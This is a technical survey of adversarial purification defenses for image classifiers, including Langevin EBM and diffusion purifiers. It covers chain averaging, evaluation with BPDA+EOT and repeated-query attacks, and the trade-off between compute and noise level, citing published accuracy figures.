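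In *PureGen*, Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024) applied the method to other data sets. On CINIC-10, a larger collection with the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, the average success rate of Narcissus fell from 62% to 7.7%, but was still 29% for the worst class. Natural accuracy fell from 86.3% to 82.4%. On Tiny ImageNet, the success rate of a different poisoning attack fell from 26% to 2%, and natural accuracy fell by 2 points.

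The method was much weaker when the attacker altered 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images, equivalent to an entire class. Narcissus then succeeded 52% of the time on average, even though each perturbation was no larger than before. The chain may leave part of the pattern in every image, which the classifier learns once it sees enough examples. A purifier based on a diffusion model, which adds noise and then removes it with a denoising network, kept the success rate to 6.4% in the same test.

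A later method doesn't require choosing a step count. *PureVQ-GAN* (Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues, 2025) passes each image once through a network that encodes it using a fixed set of 512 learned codes and then rebuilds it. Faint patterns are mostly lost because the codes can't represent them. On CIFAR-10, the Narcissus attack succeeded 1.6% of the time and natural accuracy was 94.6%, compared with 1.4% and 92.9% for the EBM in *PureGen*. Branch and colleagues report that their method is more than 50 times as fast as iterative purifiers. The accuracy comparison somewhat favours the newer method, because its network was trained on CIFAR-10 itself, while the EBM was trained on ImageNet.

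## Averaging over many chains, and what it costs

Even with a well-trained model and a suitable chain length, two chains from the same photograph can end at images that the classifier labels differently. The defense therefore runs many chains and averages the classifier's scores. Averaging makes the predicted label more reliable, but the computation grows in proportion to the number of chains.

### The ideal classifier and its estimate

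Let T(x) be the random image that results from K Langevin steps starting at x. Let f return the classifier's scores for an image, one number per class, before any conversion to probabilities. Hill and colleagues define the defended classifier as

F(x) = E[f(T(x))],

the average of the scores over all possible runs. The predicted label is the class with the highest average score. F itself isn't random, since every image has one fixed set of average scores. Nobody can compute these exactly, so the defender estimates them from H independent chains that end at the images x̂₁, …, x̂_H:

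F̂_H(x) = (f(x̂₁) + … + f(x̂_H)) / H.

The number of chains needed depends on the image. Suppose only two classes are in contention, and let the lead be the score of the correct class minus the score of the other. If the lead has mean m and standard deviation s across chains, its average over H chains has a standard deviation of s/√H. When this average is roughly normal, the defense picks the wrong label with probability

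Φ(−m√H / s).

The next table applies this to two borderline images with s = 3. On average, the correct label leads by 0.5 for one image and trails by 0.5 for the other.

| Chains | Error when the mean lead is 0.5 | Error when the mean lead is −0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 43% | 57% |
| 10 | 30% | 70% |
| 15 | 26% | 74% |
| 150 | 2% | 98% |

When the correct label leads by 0.5, a single chain is only slightly better than a coin toss. Averaging over more chains reduces the error slowly because the random scatter shrinks only with the square root of the number of chains, H. An image with a mean lead of 6 reaches the same reliability without averaging, since a single chain misclassifies it only about 2% of the time.

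When the correct label trails another label, averaging over more chains makes the result worse. A single chain still gives the right answer 43% of the time by chance, and averaging makes these chance successes rarer. More chains bring the answer closer to F, whether F is right or wrong, so averaging can't restore a class that the average chain has lost.

Averaging should therefore help more on clean images, where the correct label usually leads, than under an adaptive attack, where the attacker tries to make the mean lead negative. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* reports this pattern for a diffusion-based purifier. At one noise setting, averaging 40 runs instead of using one raised natural accuracy by 8.17 points, while robust accuracy stayed about the same. The retrained EBM of Du and colleagues gained a similar amount of natural accuracy from using 50 chains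 instead of one.

Some defenses take a majority vote over the labels instead of averaging the scores, which can give a different result. If the classifier scores "cat" 1 point above "dog" on six chains and "dog" 4 points above "cat" on four, the majority vote is "cat", but the average score is 1 point higher for "dog". Averaging uses the classifier's confidence, which helps if confident answers are usually right and hurts if a few chains end at strange images that receive extreme scores.

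The number of runs needed also varies between purifiers. *DensePure* (2022) takes a majority vote over images purified by a diffusion model. It measures certified accuracy, the share of images with a correct label that provably can't change within a given distance. This accuracy had nearly stopped rising at 40 votes.

### Averaging and what remains of the perturbation

In a single chain, the gradient shrinks the perturbation and the noise masks some of what is left. Averaging over chains removes much of this masking, because the noise differs from chain to chain while the remaining perturbation is the same in all of them.

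We can measure the effect with the ideal observer from the earlier calculations, who guesses whether a chain started from the clean or the attacked image. With H chains, the observer can average the final images, which reduces the scatter by a factor of √H and leaves the offset unchanged. The next table shows how often the observer guesses correctly after 1,500 steps at τ = 0.01, when the whole perturbation lies in one direction of spread σ.

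| Spread σ | 1 chain | 10 chains | 150 chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.2% | 50.6% | 52.3% |
| 0.15 | 58% | 74% | 99.4% |
| 0.2 | 75% | 98% | nearly 100% |
| 0.3 | 92% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

At σ = 0.15, one chain gives the observer little information about the starting image, but 150 chains almost always reveal it. At σ = 0.1, the gradient has shrunk the offset so far that even 150 chains hardly help the observer. To limit the observer to 75% accuracy at σ = 0.2, a defense using 150 chains would need about 3,500 steps instead of 1,500.

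The defense averages scores rather than images, but the same reasoning applies. If the remaining perturbation shifts the scores slightly in the same direction in every chain, the shift stays in the average. F is therefore robust only if the perturbation's effect on the average score is too small to change the label, however noisy the individual chains are.

Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, in *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, construct a simple example in which averaging cancels all the benefit of randomness. Each input is a single number, normally distributed around its label of +1 or −1 with a standard deviation of 1, and the classifier returns the number's sign. The attacker can shift the input by up to ε. The defense adds a random number with mean 1 and standard deviation σ before classification. The defender can then move the classifier's boundary from 0 to 1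 to match the shifted inputs, and finally take a majority vote over many random draws. With ε = 0.5 and σ = 1, their formulas give these accuracies, where "kept" is again the share of correctly labelled inputs that stay correct under attack:

| Classifier | Clean | Attacked | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defense | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Random shift | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Random shift, boundary moved | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
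| Random shift, boundary moved, majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

Adding randomness raises the share kept but lowers accuracy on both clean and attacked inputs. The vote then restores the lost accuracy, but it does so by returning exactly the original classifier, including its weakness. Gao and colleagues prove more generally that, in this kind of setting, robustness falls whenever the classifier's answers become less sensitive to the defense's randomness. They found the same trade-off on photographs when they retrained classifiers on randomly transformed images.

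The result applies less directly to Langevin purification. In the example, the vote can cancel the random shift because the defense does nothing else to the input. A Langevin chain also moves the image along the energy gradient, which can shrink a perturbation in a way that voting does not reverse. Even noise alone can affect an image classifier in a way that remains after voting. Randomized smoothing is a defense that takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, and its guarantees depend on the resulting classifier being different from the original network. Still, as in the example, some of the robustness measured with a single run may come from random errors that averaging removes.

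### Fifteen chains for the attack, 150 for the defense

Hill and colleagues average each of the attacker's gradients over 15 chains and the defender's final scores over 150. When they varied the number of chains, the benefit of adding more levelled off at around these values.

The attacker can use fewer chains than the defender partly because an attack has many steps. Errors in the gradients partly cancel across steps, so rough gradients can still produce an effective perturbation. The defender classifies an image from a single average, which has to be precise if the image is borderline.

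An attacker with a fixed number of gradient computations can use them for more attack steps or for more chains per step. Gao and colleagues tested this choice on simpler random defenses. Against five defenses that earlier evaluations had broken with averaged gradients, attacks without averaging succeeded at least 96% of the time, given suitable step sizes and enough steps. Averaging helped against stronger randomness. On ImageNet photographs with heavy added noise, an attack aiming for a specific wrong label and limited to 1,000 gradient computations succeeded 40.3% of the time with 100 steps of 10 samples each, and 34.8% of the time with 1,000 steps of one sample each. The Langevin attack, with 50 steps of 15 chains each, uses a similar total of 750.

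More chains reduce the random error in the gradient but not the error from BPDA's approximation, so the levelling off at about 15 chains doesn't show that the attack is close to the strongest possible. The exact-gradient attack of Du and colleagues did far more damage with only 20 chains per gradient.

#### Borderline images and repeated checks

During an attack, the evaluator must check whether each new candidate image has broken the defense. The 15 chains used for the gradient already give an average score, so using them to check the label needs no extra computation. But Hill and colleagues found borderline images whose label flips when scores are averaged over about 10 chains but is stable with about 150. Counting every such flip as a successful attack would make F look weaker than it is.

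Using 150 chains for every check would also give misleading results, because there are so many checks. The borderline image with a mean lead of 0.5 fails a 150-chain check only 2.1% of the time. Over 50 independent checks, however, it fails at least once with probability

1 − (1 − 0.021)^50 ≈ 65%.

Hill and colleagues therefore check in two stages. If the 15 attack chains give the wrong label, they run 150 fresh chains from the same image and count the attack as successful only if these also give the wrong label. The second set has to be fresh because it is run only when the first 15 chains have failed, so including those 15 in the final average would bias it towards failure.

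Each of the attack's five starts involves 51 checks, one on the initial image and one after each of the 50 steps, for a total of 255. The next table gives the chance that the borderline image counts as broken, assuming its mean lead stays at 0.5 throughout.

| Rule for counting a success | 1 check | 50 checks | 255 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 chains fail | 26% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
| 150 chains fail | 2.1% | 65% | 99.5% |
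| 15 chains fail, then 150 fresh ones | 0.5% | 24% | 75% |

The two-stage rule reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. An image that F labels correctly can still count as broken, particularly over several starts. In the longer, 1,000-step attack, this image would have a more than 99% chance of failing at least once, which supports the team's suspicion that randomness caused some of the late successes.

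The published robust accuracy of 54.9% may thus be slightly lower than F's true accuracy against BPDA+EOT. The size of this bias depends on how many images have a small positive lead, but it is probably minor compared with the opposite error from BPDA's inexact gradients. An evaluator can avoid repeated checks by saving the final image of each attack and testing it once with fresh chains, as Du and colleagues did. However, an earlier candidate may have been more harmful than the final one.

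The two-stage rule also saves computation. Checking every candidate with 150 chains would require 51 × 150 = 7,650 chains per image for each start, about ten times the number used to compute the gradients. Instead, the evaluator runs the extra 150 only for candidates that fail the first check, which needs no additional chains.

### Submitting the same image until the answer is wrong

An attacker may be able to submit one image many times and need only one wrong answer. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the "Nag Factor". If a random classifier labels an image correctly with probability p on each query, it labels it correctly on all N queries with probability p^N. A deterministic classifier gives the same answer every time, so repeating a query doesn't help the attacker. The attacker doesn't need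 gradients, because the returned label shows whether the attack worked.

The damage depends on how the errors are distributed over images. Suppose a purifier that uses one chain has 76% natural accuracy. If every image has a 76% chance of a correct label on each query, only about 6% of images are labeled correctly on all ten queries. If 76% of images are always labeled correctly and the rest never are, that share stays at 76%. Real purifiers lie between these extremes.

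Lucas and colleagues measured the effect on randomized smoothing. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image, divided them into groups, and treated each group's majority vote as one answer from the defense. They compared this with a version that reused the same noise for every query. Under repeated queries, the version with fresh noise was less robust at every group size they tried, including the 100 copies per answer used in the original defense. Taking many votes therefore reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

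Evaluations that purify each attacked image only once miss this risk. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) raised the point for diffusion purifiers and counted an attack as successful if any of several purifications led to a wrong label. *DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) repeated such tests with more accurate gradients and compared them with majority voting. Its attacks ran for up to 100 steps on 256 images per data set, with perturbation budgets of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. DiffPure is a standard diffusion purifier, and GDMP is a variant that steers the purified image back towards the input. In the "all correct" columns, an image counts only if every purification of it leads to the right label.

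| Purifier and data | Runs | All correct: clean | Attacked | Majority vote: clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 89.1% | 17.2% | 91.0% | 39.5% |
| GDMP, CIFAR-10 | 10 | 91.8% | 7.0% | 92.2% | 16.8% |
| DiffPure, ImageNet | 8 | 74.2% | 12.1% | 77.0% | 29.7% |

On clean CIFAR-10 images, the two rules differ by no more than 2 points, so different runs of these purifiers rarely disagree. The gap is much larger under attack, where voting roughly doubles robust accuracy. Many attacked images must therefore be misclassified after some runs but not after most.

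The stricter rule also penalizes the defense heavily, because the evaluator applies it at every attack step. Over 100 steps with ten runs each, a purifier that erred independently in one run in a thousand would fail on about 63% of images. The "all correct" figures are therefore realistic for a system that allows many queries and acts on a single run each time, but they underestimate the robustness of an averaged defense.

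Voting offered little protection when Kassis and colleagues used an attack that makes smooth changes across neighbouring pixels, limited by a measure of visual similarity instead of a maximum change per pixel value. With 128 runs per vote, DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to about 3%. This is hard to compare directly with the results at 8/255 because the limit is different. But the averaging formula predicts such a failure when a perturbation survives in most runs, since the majority is then wrong and more votes don't correct it.

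#### Judging F rather than one random answer

The definition of F answers part of the objection. F gives the same label however often someone submits the image, so an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting it. Random failures come from estimating F with too few chains, and the defender can make them rarer by running more. An evaluator who wants to know whether a perturbation survives the chain on average should judge F, and shouldn't count a single unlucky run against it.

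A deployed system, however, returns F̂_H, so its safety under repeated queries depends on H and the size of the lead. Suppose the defender wants less than a 1% chance of any error over 1,000 queries of the same image. The chance of error on each query must then be below about 0.001%, which requires m√H/s to be at least 4.3. With s = 3 and 150 chains, the mean lead has to be at least about 1.05. With a single chain, it would have to be almost 13. An image with a mean lead of 0.5 would need about 655 chains. These numbers are rough because they rely on the normal approximation far out in the tail.

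Repeated queries to an averaged Langevin defense thus mainly endanger images with a small lead. An attacker can look for or create such images, and doesn't have to push the mean lead below zero if it is small enough for chance to produce a wrong answer. A fair report of robust accuracy should state the number of chains per answer and the number of answers the attacker may request.

#### Reusing the same noise

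The defender can also make the system deterministic by using the same H noise sequences for every query, so that an identical image always gets the same answer. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) concludes that defenses rarely benefit from added randomness unless they have a principled reason for it. Langevin sampling has such a reason, because the chain needs noise to sample from the model, but a fixed noise sequence serves that purpose as well as a fresh one.

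Lucas and colleagues tested this on two purifiers. With the joint model of Grathwohl and colleagues, the random and fixed-noise versions were almost equally robust, whether they used one, two or five chains. With DiffPure, robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with a single fixed noise pattern. Alternating between two fixed patterns raised it to 83%, and alternating among three matched the accuracy with fresh noise. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness comes from the denoising rather than the randomness. The DiffPure percentages are probably much too high, given how far Kassis and colleagues later reduced its accuracy. Changing the noise also makes the attacker's optimization harder, which may contribute to the gap between one pattern and several.

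Fixing the noise only stops an attacker from getting a new result by resubmitting the same image. The attacker can still change one pixel slightly and submit the image again. If the chain is as sensitive to its starting point as the positive Lyapunov exponent in Mitchell's thesis suggests, that change leads to a different final image after 1,500 steps, which is almost as useful to the attacker as a fresh draw. An attacker who learns the noise sequences can also optimize against those particular chains. A defender who fixes the noise therefore still needs enough chains to keep F̂_H close to F.

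### Steps, chains and network size on a fixed budget

On an RTX 2070 Super, a consumer graphics card, the CIFAR-10 purifier of Hill and colleagues needs about 13 seconds to run 1,500 Langevin steps on 100 images in parallel. This is 0.13 seconds per chain. With 150 chains, one image takes

150 × 0.13 ≈ 20 seconds,

and the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set take about 54 hours on one card.

Attacking the defense takes longer. The 750 chains needed for the gradients take about 98 seconds per image, or about 271 GPU-hours (hours of computation on one card) for 10,000 images. This is close to the reported time of about two and a half days on four cards, which is 240 GPU-hours. The reported time may be lower because the attack can skip images it has already broken. That time covers one starting point, and five could take up to 1,200 GPU-hours, or 50 days on one card.

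Yoon and colleagues questioned whether EBM purification is practical because it requires so many steps. At 1,500 steps and 150 chains, one answer takes 225,000 evaluations of the energy gradient. A twenty-second wait may be acceptable for checking a few important images, but it is far too slow for a camera that has to react immediately. This is one reason researchers later turned to denoising purifiers, which need fewer network evaluations.

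The total time for one answer is approximately

time = H × K × c,

where c is the time one Langevin step takes for one image, here about 87 microseconds. The classifier adds little because it runs only once per chain. For a fixed time, more steps mean fewer chains. The next table keeps the time at about 20 seconds and gives the error for a borderline image with a mean lead of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 3.

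| Steps | Chains | Chance of a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 0.02% |
| 1,500 | 150 | 2% |
| 3,000 | 75 | 7% |
| 5,000 | 45 | 13% |

The table holds the lead and the scatter constant, although both change with chain length. On clean images, longer chains tend to reduce the lead as the class fades, so the disadvantage of extra steps is probably larger than the table shows. On attacked images, longer chains can increase the lead by removing more of the perturbation. At a fixed time, doubling the number of steps halves the number of chains, so an image's label becomes more reliable only if m/s rises by a factor of more than √2 (about 1.41).

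Running many short chains isn't necessarily better, however. If 500 steps leave most of the perturbation in place, the mean lead of an attacked image may be negative, and averaging over 450 chains would then make the wrong answer almost certain. The defender should first find a chain length that makes F accurate on both clean and attacked images, then add enough chains to estimate F reliably.

Network size affects the budget through c. The EBM of Hill and colleagues has fewer than 700,000 parameters, and the two earlier EBM defenses were 20 to 30 times slower per step. With one of those slower networks, 150 chains of 1,500 steps would take between 6.5 and 10 minutes per image. Only five to seven chains would finish in 20 seconds, and the borderline image would get the wrong label about a third of the time. To compensate for running 20 times fewer chains, a larger network would have to increase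 m/s by a factor of about 4.5.

The small network mattered even more for testing the defense. If each step took 20 to 30 times as long, the attack from one starting point would take 200 to 300 days on a single card instead of 10. Hill and colleagues would then have had to test only a small sample of images or use a weaker attack, which might have made the defense look stronger than it was.

Compute also limited the ImageNet experiments in *EBM Life Cycle*, which used a larger network on much larger images. The heavier attack, run on 1,600 images, averaged each gradient over 32 chains and each final answer over 64, so it needed 200 × 32 × 200, or about 1.3 million, Langevin steps per image. This is slightly more than the main CIFAR-10 attack needed, and each step took far more compute. Hill and colleagues said it was infeasible to use these resources for all their attacks. Even with 64 chains,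 the borderline image in the example would get the wrong label 9% of the time.

A defender can reduce the average computation by choosing the number of chains separately for each image. The system could run 15 chains first, and run the other 135 only if no class has a clear lead. With a standard deviation of 3 per chain, the average over 15 chains has a standard deviation of about 0.77, so a lead of 3 would be very unlikely to reverse. If nine out of ten images needed only 15 chains, the average would be 28.5 chains, or less than 4 seconds per image. The longest wait would still be about 20 seconds, and an attacker could slow the system down by submitting many borderline images.

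## The same choice in denoising purifiers: how much noise to add

Later purifiers add a lot of noise to the image and remove it with a network, instead of running a long Langevin chain. This takes far fewer steps, but the defender faces the same dilemma in choosing how much noise to add.

### One dose of noise

Yoon and colleagues call their method Adaptive Denoising Purification (ADP). It adds Gaussian noise to every pixel value once, at the start. From here on, σ is the standard deviation of this added noise, not the spread of a basin. A network that has learned to clean noisy photographs then moves the image step by step:

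x(k+1) = x(k) + α(k)·s(x(k)).

Here s(x) is the network's estimate of the slope of log p(x), so it replaces −∇U(x) in a Langevin step. These moves add no fresh noise, and the step size α(k) adapts to how quickly the slope changes. ADP makes at most eight moves per run and averages the classifier's outputs over ten runs. Each move evaluates the network twice, so classifying one image takes about 160 evaluations, compared with 225,000 for the main Langevin defense, but ADP's network is more than 40 times as large.

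The appendix gives CIFAR-10 accuracy at eight noise levels, with attacks at 8/255:

| σ | Clean images | Classifier-only attack | BPDA+EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 93.4% | 66.9% | 6.1% |
| 0.10 | 93.1% | 87.1% | 41.1% |
| 0.15 | 90.4% | 86.3% | 57.7% |
| 0.20 | 86.8% | 85.7% | 67.4% |
| 0.25 | 86.1% | 83.9% | 70.0% |
| 0.30 | 81.0% | 78.9% | 69.1% |
| 0.35 | 79.4% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
| 0.40 | 77.4% | 75.8% | 69.7% |

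The main text gives lower figures for the classifier-only attack (85.5% at σ = 0.10 and 80.2% at σ = 0.25), but the decline is similar.

Raising σ above 0.10 lowers accuracy under this weak attack because little damage is left to repair. The attacker ignored the purifier, so a little noise already destroys most of the perturbation. At σ = 0.10, accuracy is only 6 points lower on attacked images than on clean ones. Raising σ to 0.25 can recover a few of those points, but it also destroys details that the classifier needs, which lowers accuracy by 7 points on both clean and attacked images.

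A perturbation designed to defeat the purifier survives much more noise. Under BPDA+EOT, accuracy rises until σ = 0.25 and then stays near 70%, while clean accuracy keeps falling. As on the plateau in the Langevin sweep, extra noise probably removes the perturbation from some images and erases the class of others. Raising σ from 0.10 to 0.25 lowers clean accuracy by 7 points and raises accuracy under the adaptive attack by 29, so it improves overall accuracy if more than about 19% of inputs come from adaptive attackers.

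### The noising time in diffusion purification

DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced, uses a diffusion model. Such a model learns to reverse a process that turns photographs into pure static between time 0 and time 1. DiffPure runs this process only up to a time t*, which it can do in one calculation:

x(t*) = √α(t*)·x + √(1 − α(t*))·ε.

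Here ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1, and α(t) falls from 1 to almost 0 as t grows. The network then works back from t* to 0 in many small steps, each removing some noise and adding a little fresh noise. The usual setting on CIFAR-10 is t* = 0.1, which keeps about 95% of the image's contrast. If the model uses the customary pixel scale of −1 to 1, the noise is equivalent to σ ≈ 0.17 on a scale of 0 to 1.

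Nie and colleagues justify the method by proving that the distributions of clean and attacked images become steadily more alike as both go through the noising process. They measure the difference with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero only when two distributions are identical. With enough noise, the two become almost the same, so the denoiser must produce almost the same distribution of outputs from both.

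But the theorem holds for any two distributions, so adding noise also brings the distributions of cat and truck photographs closer together. And because the theorem applies to whole distributions rather than individual images, a purifier could make the clean and adversarial distributions identical and still lose every image's class, as a fully mixed Langevin chain would.

A second theorem bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean one. The bound grows with t*, but it is too loose to guarantee that the image keeps its class. On the −1 to 1 scale, one of its terms is already about 27 for a CIFAR-10 image at t* = 0.1. Yoon and colleagues set σ = 0.25 by dividing the median distance between two images by the square root of the number of pixel values, so that median is about 28 on the same scale. A purified image could therefore satisfy the bound and still be about as far from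 the clean image as an unrelated photograph is.

Noise at σ = 0.17 also doesn't hide a perturbation by itself. The ideal observer from the earlier calculations would still tell the clean and attacked images apart more than 99.99% of the time. Much of the purification therefore depends on the denoiser treating the rest of the perturbation as noise and removing it.

In the experiments, clean accuracy fell steadily as t* increased, while robust accuracy rose and then fell under each of three kinds of attack. Raising t* from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered clean accuracy from 91.0% to 89.0% and raised accuracy under BPDA+EOT from 77.4% to 81.4%. The best t* depends strongly on the task. To classify whether a person in a large portrait wears eyeglasses, Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.5 and still got 93.8% clean accuracy. Eyeglasses are a coarse feature spread over many pixels, so they remain recognizable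 under noise that would obscure a small photograph of a cat.

### What remained under stronger attacks

Nie and colleagues reported 70.6% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. They computed gradients with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards but introduces numerical errors in practice. Lee and Kim, in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, instead computed gradients through a shorter approximation of the purifier. For DiffPure, the attacker denoises in 20 large steps instead of 100 small ones, which leaves enough memory to compute the gradient directly. The attacker then tests the resulting adversarial images on the full defense.

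This lowered DiffPure's robust accuracy from 74.4% to 46.8% under the same PGD attack. A poorer imitation made the attack weaker. When it used only four denoising steps, the measured accuracy was still 62.9%. ADP's purification is short enough for an attack to use exact gradients, which halved its robust accuracy from 66.9% under BPDA to 33.5%. The BPDA+EOT column in the ADP table therefore greatly overstates robustness, and the noise level at which accuracy stops rising may also be wrong.

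Lee and Kim repeated the noise sweep with the stronger attack, dividing the whole noising process into 1,000 forward steps and varying how many they used. Clean accuracy fell as they used more steps, while robust accuracy peaked at about 200 forward steps (t* = 0.2), twice the usual setting. Weak attacks alone therefore don't explain why robust accuracy rises and then falls, although both the attack and the defense in this sweep used only five denoising steps.

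They also put a diffusion purifier in front of classifiers that already had adversarial training. One of these classifiers had 69.0% robust accuracy alone, 58.2% with 100 forward steps of noise and 53.0% with 200. Nie and colleagues had found that the combination helped, but they had used adjoint gradients. For a classifier that already resists small perturbations, purification seems to remove more useful information than harmful information.

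### Where the class disappears

Accuracy alone doesn't show when an image loses its class. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Classifier Guidance Enhances Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification by Preserving Predictive Information*, tracked the classifier's confidence during denoising. Its confidence in the true label declined gradually, then collapsed after about 90 steps, while its confidence in the attacker's label overtook it. They attribute this to "over-purification".

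The evidence for that reading is weak. The curve averages 14 images, all chosen because the attack had succeeded, so the final prediction had to be wrong. Zhang and colleagues also switched off the random noise during this measurement. If they used DiffPure's step size, the process had 100 steps, and the collapse came when the image was almost free of noise. The denoiser may have destroyed the class, but a surviving perturbation could also have taken effect once the noise was gone. The same paper shows a clearer case of class loss, in which DiffPure turned an image of a frog into something like a bird.

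Experiments on clean images avoid this ambiguity. In *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024) added noise to ImageNet photographs up to a chosen time and then denoised them. They passed 10,000 originals and their denoised versions through an image classifier and compared its internal responses layer by layer. Early layers respond to local details such as edges and textures, and the last layer gives the class scores.

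The early layers changed smoothly as the noise increased. The class scores stayed similar to the original image's at first, then changed abruptly around the middle of the noising process. Beyond that point, the early layers were the most similar to the original. In one example, a leopard became a wolf with similar eyes, nose and ears, and with still more noise it became a butterfly with the leopard's colours and black spots.

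This is awkward for purification because the class can disappear while local details survive, and a perturbation is also a pattern of small local changes. The denoiser may well remove the perturbation sooner than a leopard's spots, since it isn't a natural detail, but the experiment doesn't show that all of it disappears before the class does.

Sclocchi and colleagues explain the abrupt change with an artificial model of images. A class label produces s symbols, each of these produces s more, and so on down to the "pixels". There are v possible symbols, and each can turn into any of m allowed combinations. Suppose an observer who knows all the rules can identify each symbol at one level with probability p. At the level above, the probability is approximately

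p′ = (p^s + fc(1 − p^s)) / (p^s + f(1 − p^s)),

where f = m/v^(s−1) and c = (m − 1)/(mv − 1). The formula applies again at each level up to the class.

With v = 32, m = 8 and s = 2, the values used in the simulations, the turning point is p ≈ 0.29. If noise leaves each pixel symbol recognizable with probability 0.35, this probability rises with each level and reaches 0.97 for the class after ten levels. If it starts at 0.25, it falls to 0.03, which is no better than guessing among 32 classes. Above the turning point, neighbouring symbols correct each other's errors because only a quarter of all combinations are allowed, while below it the errors accumulate.

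Where the class change appears depends on how it is measured. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) compares images using CLIP, a network trained on pictures and their captions, and places the change at about 0.6 to 0.7 of the noising process instead of one half. This estimate uses 128 runs from each of 344 starting images.

Both values are far above the t* = 0.15 that DiffPure uses on ImageNet, so most of DiffPure's accuracy loss on clean ImageNet photographs probably comes from blurred or altered details rather than from a completely different subject. Those details matter when a classifier must separate 1,000 classes.

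Purifiers for small images, such as those in CIFAR-10, seem to work much closer to the point where the class is lost than purifiers for larger images do. With the usual noise schedule, the halfway point corresponds to σ ≈ 1.7 for a 256-by-256 image. Shrinking that image to 32 by 32 averages blocks of 64 pixels, which reduces the noise eightfold, to about 0.21, close to what ADP and DiffPure add to CIFAR-10 images. The comparison is rough, because CIFAR-10 has broader classes that should survive more noise.

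### Steering the denoiser

#### Towards the input

GDMP steers DiffPure's denoising steps back towards the input to preserve the picture's content. Lee and Kim tested it on CIFAR-10 with two measures of closeness, the mean squared difference between pixel values and SSIM, which compares local structure:

| Steering | Clean images | BPDA | PGD with direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
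| Squared difference | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| SSIM | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

Steering with SSIM gains six points on clean images but lowers robustness by more than 30 points under the stronger attack. Under BPDA, steering appears not to reduce robustness at all. The input contains the perturbation, so a purifier that stays close to the input tends to restore the perturbation. Du and Mordatch's limit on pixel movement had the same weakness.

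#### Towards a confident label

Zhang and colleagues instead use the classifier to guide denoising. At each step they add λ∇log p(y|x) to the denoising direction, where y is the classifier's current most probable label and λ sets the strength of the guidance. This pushes the image away from the boundaries between classes. They also skip the initial noise and rely on the noise that the denoising steps add.

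At λ = 1, the best setting, clean accuracy was 90.0% and robust accuracy under AutoAttack was 73.1%, compared with 89.0% and 70.6% for DiffPure. These gains are uncertain because the attack used adjoint gradients, the method that had overstated DiffPure's robustness by more than 27 points. Steering is also risky when the perturbation has already fooled the classifier, because the most likely label is then the wrong one and steering makes the image a better example of the wrong class. Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *NADD*.

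#### Less noise for images that look clean

Yoon and colleagues tried to avoid the trade-off by first checking whether an image had been attacked. Attacked images usually have a longer slope vector s(x), so the defender can add less noise to images whose s(x) is short. Clean accuracy rose to 95.7%, and accuracy under BPDA+EOT stayed at 69.9%. But BPDA+EOT was not designed to shorten s(x). Yoon and colleagues had also built attacks that account for the purifier's response, and images from those attacks were harder to detect.

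#### Several small doses

Lee and Kim split the noise over eight rounds of noising and denoising: four with 30 forward steps, two with 50 and two with 125. On CIFAR-10 this gave 90.2% clean accuracy and 55.8% robust accuracy. The robust accuracy was 9 points higher than DiffPure's under the same kind of attack, with practically no loss on clean images. Adversarially trained classifiers of the same size reached about 66% robust accuracy. The attacker had to approximate the eight rounds with a shorter version, so the true robust accuracy of Lee and Kim's method may be lower.

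#### Much more noise and a pull back

Nguyen and colleagues use the name "purification error" for the case in which the denoiser returns an image of another class. Their method, NADD, adds far more noise than DiffPure and corrects the path back. The procedure is:

1. Add noise with a standard deviation of 16 in the model's units. If pixel values run from −1 to 1, this is eight times the range from black to white.
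2. Choose a target by moving a short random distance from the input, in a random direction. The possible targets form a ring around the input.
3. At each denoising step, combine the network's move with a pull towards the target. The pull weakens as the noise decreases.
4. Stop pulling when the noise level has fallen to about 0.585, and let the network finish alone.

The heavy noise leaves very little information about the picture, so the pull toward the target has to restore the class. The target comes from the attacked image, so the pull can also restore the perturbation. The ring doesn't cancel the perturbation, because a random direction in 3,072 dimensions almost never points against it.

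When Nguyen and colleagues kept the pull on until the end, robust accuracy was close to zero. Stopping it earlier improved robust accuracy but lowered clean accuracy, whereas changing the initial noise hardly affected clean accuracy. The trade-off therefore depends mainly on when the pull stops rather than on how much noise is added. A noise level of 0.585 corresponds to σ ≈ 0.29 on the 0-to-1 scale, so the last part of the process, which runs without the pull, resembles an ordinary purifier with slightly more noise than ADP.

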